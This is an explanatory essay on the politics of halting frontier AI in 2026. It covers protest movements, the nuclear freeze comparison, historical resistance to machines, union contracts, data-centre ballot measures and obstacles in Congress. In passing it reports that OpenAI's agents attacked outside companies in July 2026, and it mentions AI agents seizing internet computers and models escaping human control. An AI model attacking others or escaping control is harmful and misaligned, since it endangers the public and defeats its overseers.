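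In September 2026, public warnings from some AI company insiders may have encouraged others to speak out. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, publicly accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The same day, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Two days later, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI "might kill everyone and we need to slow down". By 14 September, both Amodei and Altman had publicly warned about the pace or danger of AI. Each statement probably made the next less risky for its author. But they had all seen the same incidents that summer, and more than a thousand employees had signed an open letter in July, so they may have spoken for the same reasons without influencing each other.

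Kuran's theory implies that a quiet public won't necessarily stay quiet. But it can't predict when a movement will grow, because hidden preferences and thresholds become visible only after people have acted. A critic could fairly say that it explains every sudden uprising only in hindsight.

### Campaigners who fear different things

People who organise against AI have also disagreed about what to fear. After the 2023 letter calling for a pause, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, published a reply. They argued that the letter concentrated on imaginary future minds and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and using people's data without permission. Campaigners who fear human extinction answer that it would be far worse than any present harm.

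The disagreement is partly practical. Banning the training of larger models wouldn't stop police from arresting people because a face recognition system misidentified them. A ban on face recognition could prevent those arrests, but it wouldn't keep a superintelligence under control. The two groups therefore competed for attention, donors and legislators' time. But talk of extinction doesn't seem to make the public care less about present harms. In experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about harms such as bias and misinformation. They remained more worried about those harms than about catastrophe.

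Extinction is also a less popular reason to act than economic harm. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters who had to choose leaned towards economic disruption as a greater worry than AI escaping human control. A campaign about extinction alone would probably stay small, and one about jobs alone might accept retraining and taxes without a halt to frontier AI development.

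Irreplaceable tries to unite both groups behind a freeze. Its appeal lists stolen work, lost jobs, damage to the climate and surveillance, alongside quotations from AI researchers about human extinction. People joined the walkout with very different aims. Denver7 reported that a student organiser in Colorado talked about climate justice, cheating and jobs for programmers, while the Denver organiser asked for a statewide moratorium and strict rules on data centres. Teachers in Boston wanted "schools, not screens". The common slogan makes the coalition larger, but a politician could satisfy many of these people with measures that do not restrict frontier development.

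### The nuclear freeze campaign

In early December 2026, Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, with a budget of at least a million dollars, according to WPXI. It presents the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s as its model. The comparison is useful because the freeze campaign also concerned a danger to all of humanity and brought enormous numbers of people onto the streets.

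The arms control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote the nuclear freeze movement's founding text in 1980. She asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Voters could understand the demand without technical knowledge. It was what people in AI policy would call a conditional pause. Both sides would stop together and check each other, so the United States would not have to disarm or trust the Soviet Union.

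The nuclear freeze campaign grew through existing organisations. Quakers and other peace groups adopted it first, followed by churches, doctors' groups and unions. Supporters took the proposal to New England town meetings, where residents could vote for it in a single evening, and most of Vermont's towns did so in March 1982. On 12 June 1982, up to a million people demonstrated in New York's Central Park. Later that year the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, and polls put national support at around 70 percent.

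The turnout at the nuclear freeze marches suggests that the threat of extinction can mobilise people, abstract as it is. People marched even though each of them had only a tiny chance of preventing a nuclear war and would have gained just as much from a freeze by staying at home. But they knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and the government of the time talked openly about fighting a nuclear war. AI has not caused a comparable disaster, and many of the people who fear it also use it every day.

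The campaign's direct results were modest. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it voted to fund development of the new MX missile. The Senate rejected a freeze by 58 to 40 that October. American missiles began arriving in Europe before the end of the year. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states against a challenger who supported it. Many voters evidently favoured a freeze but cared more about other things.

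Irreplaceable leaves this out, saying only that a million people filled Central Park and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". In 1987 the superpowers signed a treaty to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit, because it pushed Reagan towards negotiation. Others give more weight to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons, or to the American build-up that the movement had opposed. The movement probably made it easier for Reagan to negotiate, but it never obtained the freeze it asked for.

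An AI freeze would be harder to win in one respect, because private investors pay for frontier AI. Congress could have stopped the American nuclear weapons programme by refusing to fund it, but to stop AI it would have to pass a law, probably over a presidential veto. Forsberg's proposal also accounted for what the rival would do. Trazzi's marchers similarly ask each company to pause if the others credibly do the same, but Irreplaceable directs its demand mainly at Congress, which cannot bind China.

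### Growth in late 2026

It was more accurate to say that AI had no protest movement before autumn 2026 than it is now. In 2025 the head of a research group on protest movements wrote in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* that no mass mobilisation on AI existed. The article listed five things movements need: shared grievances, a shocking event, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and a political system open to change. According to the article, people were still more infatuated with AI than afraid of it.

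Several of these conditions have since improved. OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies in July 2026, unions and national campaign groups joined in August, and the November elections gave the House and Senate to a party that wants more regulation. Each march earlier in the year had taken place in one city, but the October walkout reached more than 50, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*. Without a national count, nobody can say how much total turnout rose, and the turnout of two dozen outside OpenAI's office suggests that many sites were small.

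The nuclear freeze campaign drew its largest crowd, in Central Park, about 26 months after Forsberg's text. At the same speed, Irreplaceable would draw its largest crowd in autumn 2028. In September 2026, Amodei thought that a group of AI agents capable of taking over a large share of the internet's computers might be 6 to 12 months away.

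## When threatened workers and towns have blocked a technology

Most people who worry about AI would share its harms with everyone else, but a weaver replaced by a machine or a family living beside a new data centre has much more to lose than the average person. If Olson was right that people do little about scattered losses, concentrated losses should produce stronger resistance. They often have, but anger alone has rarely stopped a technology.

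### Guilds and royal bans

In early modern Europe, craftsmen could often persuade a ruler to ban a machine that threatened their trade. Most skilled trades in a town had a guild, which decided who could practise the trade and how. Guild members knew each other, and the guild could punish anyone who broke its rules, so free riding was less of a problem than in a large group.

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey gives examples of rulers and guilds blocking new technology in *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* (MIT Sloan Management Review). In 1523 King Sigismund of Poland forbade craftsmen to devise or use any new invention, and England's Stuart kings blocked machines on several occasions. Chinese guilds kept their power for much longer. In 1876 they opposed a company's plan for a steam-powered cotton mill in Shanghai so fiercely that local officials refused to support it.

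Frey calls this the "technology trap". In Aviva Investors' *The technology trap* (2019), he explains that guilds rejected any technology that threatened their jobs, and monarchs sided with them. Rulers feared that unemployed craftsmen would riot, while the benefits of a new machine were uncertain and went mostly to other people. Economic growth was slow as a result. Average incomes in Spain hardly rose between the first and eighteenth centuries, which Frey blames partly on opposition to new technology, according to FEPS's *Automation a boon or bane for workers*.

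Historians disagree about how much harm the guilds did. S. R. Epstein argued that they helped new techniques spread, because they trained apprentices and their members carried skills from town to town. Sheilagh Ogilvie replies that guilds mainly protected their members' incomes and often blocked methods that threatened those incomes.

A local ban could also send a technology elsewhere. The ribbon loom let one person weave many ribbons at once. Several German cities banned it in the seventeenth century, and in 1685 the emperor banned it throughout the Holy Roman Empire. Basel, in Switzerland, allowed the loom and became a centre of ribbon weaving.

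### The Luddites

According to Frey, British governments were the first to side with innovators against rioting workers. From 1769, destroying machinery carried the death penalty. Workers also often petitioned Parliament to keep machines out, but Parliament ignored them, according to an essay from RIETI, a Japanese research institute.

The Luddites began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and the movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The government sent 12,000 troops, more than the Duke of Wellington took to the Peninsular War against Napoleon in 1808, according to *Political machinery* (Frey, Berger and Chen, 2018). In 1812 Parliament made breaking stocking frames punishable by death, and in January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. The last attacks came in 1816, and manufacturers kept using the machines.

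These workers had good reason to feel cheated. Frey and colleagues report that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 14 percent. Working hours rose by about 20 percent, so hourly pay probably fell. The economic historian Gregory Clark has more optimistic wage figures, but a rise in the average wage would have been little comfort to handloom weavers, whose pay collapsed.

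Historians also dispute what the Luddites wanted. Eric Hobsbawm described much machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Stocking frames had been in use for two centuries, and the Nottinghamshire knitters mostly attacked frames belonging to employers who cut pay or sold shoddy goods. The Yorkshire cloth finishers did want to keep new machines out. If Hobsbawm is right about Nottinghamshire, the survival of the machines there is weak evidence that workers could not block a technology, because many of them weren't trying to.

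### The threshing-machine riots of 1830

A larger wave of riots began in the English countryside in August 1830. Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing grain by hand to separate it from its husks. A horse-driven threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold. By the end of the year, rioters claiming to follow an imaginary "Captain Swing" had burned barns, attacked officials and damaged 514 threshing machines.

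In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added machines recorded in farm surveys, and compared the results with riot records for 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 13.6 percent of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1 percent of parishes with one.

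That comparison could be misleading, since farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. The early machines were profitable only for threshing wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, but soil had not predicted unrest before 1830. Using only the differences in machine use that soil explains, they estimate that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

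Each threshing machine probably led to far fewer than the estimated 6.5 riots, because the advertisements used to count machines miss most of them. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these parishes appear in the advertisements. If the advertisements record about one machine in nine, the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large compared with the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

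Machines were only one cause of the riots. Bad harvests and the loss of common land had already made labourers poorer, and Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match. Machines were associated with about a third as many riots in parishes near manufacturing towns as in more distant ones, probably because workers near the towns could find other jobs.

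The army put down the riots, and courts passed 252 death sentences, 19 of which were carried out. But the rioters may have achieved more than the Luddites. According to the abstract of a 2017 draft, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, technology adoption and patenting grew more slowly for decades in the areas with riots. The published abstract does not repeat this result, so it deserves some caution. If it is correct, the riots discouraged farmers from buying machines, even though the labourers could not vote and the army defeated them.

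### When rulers block a technology

In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people who lose only money, like the Luddites, have rarely stopped a major technology. They argue that those who block a technology have political power and expect the technology to weaken their hold on it. People without political power can't block it, and people who are sure to keep their power do better by allowing the technology and taxing the gains.

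In their model, a monopolist controls the government and a rival has a better technology. Blocking the rival costs C. If the monopolist blocks it, the monopolist keeps its profit Π and stays in power with probability q. If it lets the rival in, it loses that profit and stays in power with probability s, which is no higher than q, but while in power it can collect R in taxes from the rival. Either way, being in power is worth a further P in taxes on the public. The monopolist blocks the technology when

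(q − s)P + Π − sR > C

Suppose P is 100, Π is 10, R is 20, C is 5 and q is 0.9. If the new technology doesn't affect the monopolist's hold on power, s is also 0.9. The left side is then −8, so the monopolist lets the rival in. If the technology lowers s to 0.6, the left side is 28 and the monopolist blocks the rival, although it could collect twice its old profit in taxes from the rival. The monopolist starts blocking when s falls to about 0.79.

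Acemoglu and Robinson apply the argument to railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of track and Germany 5,856, while the much larger Russian empire had 501 and the Habsburg empire 1,357. Landowners held power in all four. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that British and German landowners expected to keep power, while the Russian and Habsburg elites feared that industry would bring revolution.

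They call their explanation of the difference speculative. A simpler explanation for Britain is that rents and land prices rose there during the first half of the century, so landowners had little reason to object. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, also conclude that elites are unlikely to block development when they are either firmly entrenched or facing strong political competition. Tucker (2013), in *Leave it to losers*, complains that Acemoglu's models "appear to point in every direction at once". Nobody can observe how likely a ruler thought he was to lose power, so almost any decision can be made to fit the models.

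Frey puts more weight on competition between states. In his account, British governments changed sides when they began to worry more about falling behind foreign rivals than about riots at home. Frey and colleagues write that the government considered machinery critical to Britain's position in trade. Russia's history also supports this view, because the tsars began to favour industry after defeat in the Crimean War showed how vulnerable backwardness had made them.

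In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a foreign threat lowers q, the chance that a ruler who blocks a new technology keeps power, because an enemy who has the technology may defeat him. If q falls from 0.9 to 0.65 in the example while s stays at 0.6, the ruler's expected gain from blocking drops from 28 to 3, which is less than the cost of blocking. But European states had fought each other for centuries while still banning machines, so rivalry alone doesn't explain when Britain stopped blocking them. Frey also notes that British guilds had lost much of their influence as markets became more connected.

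Both theories help explain why governments now side with AI developers, who promise economic growth and an advantage over rivals. But Acemoglu and Robinson's theory predicts that officials would try to block superintelligence if they came to believe it would take away their power.

### Writers, actors and dockworkers

Workers today have rights that the Luddites lacked. In Axios' *The anti-robot uprising is coming* (2018), Frey said that people can now "vote against automation" instead of rioting. But their votes may not affect the technology. Frey and colleagues estimated that Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016 if exposure to industrial robots had not increased in the preceding years. Yet Trump hardly mentioned technology in that campaign and did not promise to restrict robots.

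Unions have won more specific limits. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for 118 days. In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days, and ratified a new contract the following February.

| Workers | What the contract requires | What it still allows |
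|---|---|---|
| Film and television writers (2023) | AI output does not count as literary or source material, so it cannot reduce a writer's credit or pay. Studios cannot make writers use AI, and must tell them if material they hand over is AI-generated. | A studio can generate ideas or drafts with AI and pay a writer to rework them. The union reserved its right to object to training AI on scripts, but won no ban. |
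| Film and television actors (2023) | A studio needs an actor's consent, with a reasonably specific description of the use, to make and use a digital replica. For new scenes in the same production, it pays for the days the actor would have worked. | Studios can use wholly synthetic performers if they notify the union and bargain over those who replace human actors. |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers (2025 to 2030) | No fully automated terminals or equipment. Employers need agreement on staffing before they introduce semi-automated equipment. | Employers can install semi-automated cranes, reportedly if they add one worker for each. |

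The Hollywood contracts control who gets credit and pay when studios use AI, but hardly limit what the technology can do. The ban on fully automated ports does limit technology, but the dockworkers already had it in their previous contract. Their leader, Harold Daggett, also demanded a ban on semi-automation and did not get it. None of these contracts restricts the development of AI, and the unions did not ask for that.

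Still, these workers won more than most, chiefly because their employers could not operate without them. East and Gulf Coast ports handle about half of US container imports. JPMorgan estimated that a strike there would cost the economy $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion a day, or more than $80,000 for each striking worker, though some of the delayed trade would happen later. The Hollywood strikes stopped most scripted production, and AI in 2023 could not write or perform a film that a studio would release. Each union represented most workers in its trade and bargained with a group of employers, so a studio or port operator could not easily gain an advantage by refusing the terms.

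The dockworkers had political support too. In December 2024 Trump, then president-elect, said the money saved by port automation was nowhere near the harm it did to American workers. He has since taken a very different view of limits on AI.

Strikers have this leverage only while employers lack a substitute for them. In 1907 New York's lamplighters went on strike and left 25,000 gaslights unlit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. A few roads in Central Park stayed bright because they already had electric lights. The strike darkened most of Manhattan for an evening, but it also showed an advantage of replacing the lamplighters with electric lights. An AI that could write a good film would weaken the writers' union in the same way.

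### Why junior office workers have less leverage

Amodei's warning about jobs concerned entry-level office workers, who have little power to block AI. They are scattered across thousands of employers in law, finance, marketing and software. About 6 percent of US private-sector workers belong to a union, and around 1 percent do in finance and in professional and technical services. If the junior analysts at one bank went on strike, competitors could take its business, and the bank would have a new reason to test how much of their work AI can do.

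Many of the people who lose out were never hired, since the decline in employment that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers came mostly from reduced hiring. A graduate who gets no offer from a company cannot strike against it, and usually doesn't know whether AI was the reason.

Leaving vacancies unfilled also spreads the loss across everyone who applies. Suppose 50,000 graduates apply for 1,000 jobs, each worth $30,000 more than the next best option. If employers leave 200 of the jobs unfilled, 200 people lose $30,000 each, but nobody knows who they are. Each applicant's chance of a job falls from 2 percent to 1.6 percent, an expected loss of $120. If the employers had dismissed 200 existing workers instead, the total loss would be the same $6 million, but the workers would know each other and could hire a lawyer.

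A union might not help these graduates much either, because it answers to people who already have jobs. Its members might accept a contract that protects them from dismissal but lets the employer stop hiring. Young graduates also have more alternatives than a farm labourer had in 1830, such as retraining or looking for work in another field, and the threshing riots suggest that people with alternatives protest less.

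Licensed professions have a stronger position and most resemble the old guilds. In August 2025, for example, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The state branch of the National Association of Social Workers supported the law. The law may well protect patients, but it also protects therapists' work, and it is hard to say how much each reason mattered.

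### How towns have fought data centres

The neighbours of a proposed data centre know exactly what they object to, unlike an unemployed graduate. Local governments in the United States also have much control over land use, so a small group of residents can have a large effect.

The group that blocks a technology can be small. In the small city of Upper Sandusky, Ohio, residents filled public meetings to oppose a $900 million data centre, and its developer withdrew its zoning request. Residents then proposed a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. After officials rejected many of their signatures, they had only hours to collect more, and the proposal qualified for the ballot with 229 signatures, 17 more than it needed. More than 76 percent of voters approved the ban, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

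Ballot measures against data centres spread quickly in 2026. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, held the first in the country, according to *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). Residents voted 66 to 34 percent to make the city ask voters before creating large tax districts, which it can use to finance development. The rule applied only to future projects, so it did not stop the data centre campus that had prompted it. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres permanently by 86 to 14 percent. The ban stopped at least one project that was almost ready to build, according to *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (CP&DR, 2026), which noted that such protests rarely succeed.

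Many campaigns never reached a vote. In Missouri, a judge ruled that a tax incentive in Independence was not subject to a referendum, and campaigners in Joplin collected only about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led groups had no ballot measure to vote on. They challenged the pollution from xAI's data centre and the lack of public oversight, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), but xAI kept building.

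### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose the more restrictive option in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In one of those 40, voters only kept existing limits, by refusing to open public land to data centres. The industry's only success was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the town approves large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

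Other counts are slightly higher. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consulting firm that counted 44 approved restrictive measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026* that the website Ballotpedia listed at least 50 measures for all of 2026, and that voters had decided 47 of these by the day after the election, 46 of them for tighter limits. The safest estimate is therefore that about 40 restrictive measures passed in November.

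Many of the successful measures were milder than Mother Jones's description of them as bans or halts to all planned facilities. The most common type, especially in the Midwest, was a limit on power demand, typically 25 megawatts. Others required voter approval for large projects or paused construction for 180 days. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted at least six places that banned data centres outright. A Kansas measure bans, for ten years, facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift the ban.

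Campaign spending does not easily explain the results. About 77 percent of those who voted on the measures chose limits. Yet technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate from the opposition group Data Center Resistance, quoted in Mother Jones. The group has an interest in that figure, but the margins would be striking even if the spending advantage were much smaller. Residents already had strong opinions about a site they could drive past, and advertisements could not easily change those opinions.

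### Whether local limits slow AI

Local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of US data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months, according to Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs. The November votes added more. Sunbury, Ohio, for example, adopted a 25-megawatt limit by more than three to one. Alaska Native News reported that the limit would block a $2 billion data centre that Amazon planned to start building in 2028.

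These totals do not show how much computing power AI companies have lost, because a delayed project may still open and a blocked one may open elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a huge data centre called Project Blue. Its developer, Beale Infrastructure, redesigned it to use less water and pursued it on the same site, outside the city limits.

Developers can also prepare for local refusals by proposing more sites than they need. Suppose a company needs five sites and each town has an 80 percent chance of saying yes, independently of the others. If it proposes exactly five, it has a 33 percent chance of getting them all. If it proposes seven, it has an 85 percent chance of getting at least five. The extra proposals cost money, but far less than a year's delay. The United States has more than 35,000 municipalities and townships, so developers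 have many other places to ask.

Local limits don't apply to most sites that already have permission, because state laws often protect existing approvals. National Law Review adds that owners of approved sites may even gain, since fewer new competitors means higher rents. Lawyers wrote the article for developers and investors, but had no obvious reason to invent that benefit. It also reports that demand for data centres remains strong.

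A 25-megawatt limit would still allow powerful AI. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site of that size could run about 18,000 H100 chips. In a year, they could complete a training run of roughly 2 × 10^26 operations, ten times what outsiders estimate for GPT-4. But the limit would rule out the much larger sites that companies now want for training and serving customers, so it could raise costs or make companies split the work among several sites.

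Opponents of data centers in Ohio worry mainly about electricity bills and the reliability of the grid, according to a professor quoted by FOX 2 Detroit. If a town refuses a data center and the company builds it in another state, the town avoids those problems. But a model that escaped human control would threaten the town no matter where the company had trained it.

Statewide moratoria would be harder to avoid than local ones, because developers could not get around them by proposing another site in the same state. In 2026 Maine's legislature voted to pause data centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, according to MultiState (2026), a company that tracks state legislation. Oregon has paused some permits. In Ohio, supporters of a constitutional amendment to impose a 25-megawatt limit on data centres needed 413,487 signatures by July. The amendment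 did not reach the November ballot, though they may try again.

Ohio's next governor, Amy Acton, supported a statewide moratorium during her campaign, and Texas's next governor, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate one. Both would probably need their legislatures' approval to impose it. If several large states stopped construction together, companies would have to wait, outbid each other for the remaining sites or build abroad. Frontier development would then probably slow for a time, even though most people voting for the limits wanted only quieter neighbourhoods and lower bills.

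## Why legislatures lag behind voters

A federal halt to frontier AI, like a statewide moratorium on data centres, would probably need legislative approval. Legislatures can fall behind voters even when companies have little influence over them, because they often have to decide before anyone knows how much harm a technology will do, and because their rules let a minority block what a majority wants.

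### Too early to know, too late to change

The British scholar David Collingridge described the first problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. In the 1900s, for instance, a British royal commission on motor cars worried most about the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time a technology's harm is clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

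Waiting for evidence can still be sensible. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of doing $200 billion of harm. A limit that would prevent the harm costs $10 billion today, and the cost doubles every two years. Acting now prevents an expected loss of $20 billion, for an average net gain of $10 billion. Waiting six years for proof gains slightly more, $12 billion on average, if no harm happens in the meantime. The limit then costs $80 billion, but lawmakers impose it only in the one case in ten where the danger is real. If proof takes ten years, the limit costs $320 billion, which is more than the harm it would prevent, so it is no longer worth imposing even when the danger is known.

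Waiting for evidence helps only if the evidence arrives soon and before the harm. That is more likely with unemployment than with extinction. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct later. A law that kept AI systems easy to switch off would be consistent with this advice, although it would not make businesses less dependent on them.

The historian Thomas Hughes argued that established technologies are hard to change because a large technical system gains "momentum" as its machines, companies, engineers, laws and customers come to depend on each other. In a 1969 article he described how the German chemical company BASF developed high-pressure equipment to make ammonia. After the First World War it looked for other uses for the equipment and its engineers' skills, and began making petrol from coal. The petrol could not compete with imports, and in 1933 IG Farben, which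 BASF had merged into, signed an agreement with the Nazi government that guaranteed sales of the petrol.

AI has gained some of this momentum. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that OpenAI's Chris Lehane says more than a billion people regularly use the company's products. But Hughes did not think momentum made a system unstoppable, and AI may have less of it than older systems. A dam can last a century, while AI chips become outdated within several years, so companies have to keep deciding to invest.

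### What the federal bills would do

The strictest federal bill of 2026, summarised by Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke the rules could be dissolved, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the pause at home would not depend on them.

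The bill combines a ban with a moratorium, and how much it would stop depends on its definitions. Its summary defines a superintelligent AI system as one that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Some people would say existing models already qualify. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or modify their own functions. Depending on how strictly regulators interpret that provision, it could cover today's models or only much more capable systems.

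The FRONTIER Act is milder and has support in both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would require the largest developers to publish information about their models, write plans to manage severe risks, report serious incidents and accept independent audits.

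It would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to suspend developing, releasing or internally using a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such an order could halt one company's work within days. But the secretary would have to find that the danger was imminent, and a government that saw AI mainly as a race would be reluctant to make that finding.

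### Where a bill can die

Every bill must pass at least one committee in each chamber, unless party leaders or a special procedure bypass the committees. The chair controls the committee's agenda and can block a bill by never scheduling a vote. For example, a Senate bill with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations went to the Commerce Committee in September 2025. In June 2026, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) still showed no further action, and only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it.

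AI is especially awkward for committees because it affects so many subjects. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. They split up the draft because, Saxena reports, as many as eight House committees would have had jurisdiction over it. Eleven bills, mostly on less disputed subjects such as research and education, passed the Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

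A single committee for AI could reduce this problem, but creating one would take power from existing chairs. Lau and colleagues write that some incoming Democratic chairs in the House were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their jurisdictions. They also have a better reason to oppose it, since their staff already know the subjects AI affects and a new panel would take months to organise. House members can also force a bill out of committee if 218 sign a petition, but members of the majority party rarely defy their leaders this way.

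Party leaders decide when the whole chamber votes. In September 2026, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to hold a vote on AI safeguards and cancel a recess that would last until early November. Johnson had already rejected an emergency session because he thought hasty regulation would make the United States lose the race with China, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

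Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported in June that many Democrats would rather pass a law after the election, when they might get more of the credit. They could also hope to write a stronger law then. Waiting was rational for the party, but half a year is a long delay for people who fear that dangerous models are months away.

From January 2027 Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They will still need Republican votes to pass most bills, because 41 senators can block them by refusing to end debate (a filibuster). A bill that President Trump vetoes becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber vote to override him. The figures in the table apply if every member votes and all Democrats agree.

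| What the bill must get past | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House majority | 218 | 259 | None |
| Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Veto, in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Veto, in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that a bill's fate depends on the members whose votes would end a filibuster or override a veto. Here, the deciding senator on an override would be the eleventh most sympathetic of 44 Republicans. About half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, so an override would be possible if Republican members of Congress shared their voters' views. But members seldom vote against a president of their own party, and Congress has overridden fewer than one in ten regular vetoes.

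Congress can sometimes overcome a president's opposition by adding a measure to a bill that has to pass. In the last weeks of Trump's first term, it overrode his veto of the annual defence bill, which he opposed partly because it didn't repeal a law protecting online platforms from lawsuits. Lawmakers are trying to add limits on chip exports to this year's defence bill. Trump may also sign some AI rules willingly, though he is much less likely to sign a law that halts development. He has said he favours "kill switches", which would let developers or officials shut down dangerous systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*.

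### The dispute over preemption

Many members of Congress want federal AI rules but disagree about whether those rules should preempt, or override, state laws. Suppose 45 percent of legislators will accept federal rules only if states remain free to go further, 30 percent will accept them only if they override state laws, and 25 percent want no new rules. Three-quarters want federal rules, but the first version fails by 55 to 45 and the second by 70 to 30.

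Supporters of preemption say that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and be hardest for small ones to follow. Opponents reply that states have protected people while Congress did nothing. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, rejects "any attempt to tie the hands of states", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

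Congress has rejected preemption more than once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add preemption to the defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models but let them regulate how people use them. States could keep rules on chatbots for children, for example, but could not stop a dangerous training run.

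Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act in November so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes. They would probably please many Democrats but could lose Trahan the Republican votes she needs in the Senate.

Trump has also tried to restrain states without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered his administration to challenge burdensome state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that had them. Six months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reported no sign that the administration had done either. Informal pressure was more effective in Utah. A Republican legislator there told NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to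 move on AI* (2026) that his bill never reached a vote after the White House sent a one-line memo calling it "unfixable".

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an AI accord with Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. WPXI reports that the accord relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, and leaves room for future regulation. It also calls for each company to have a board committee that oversees safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

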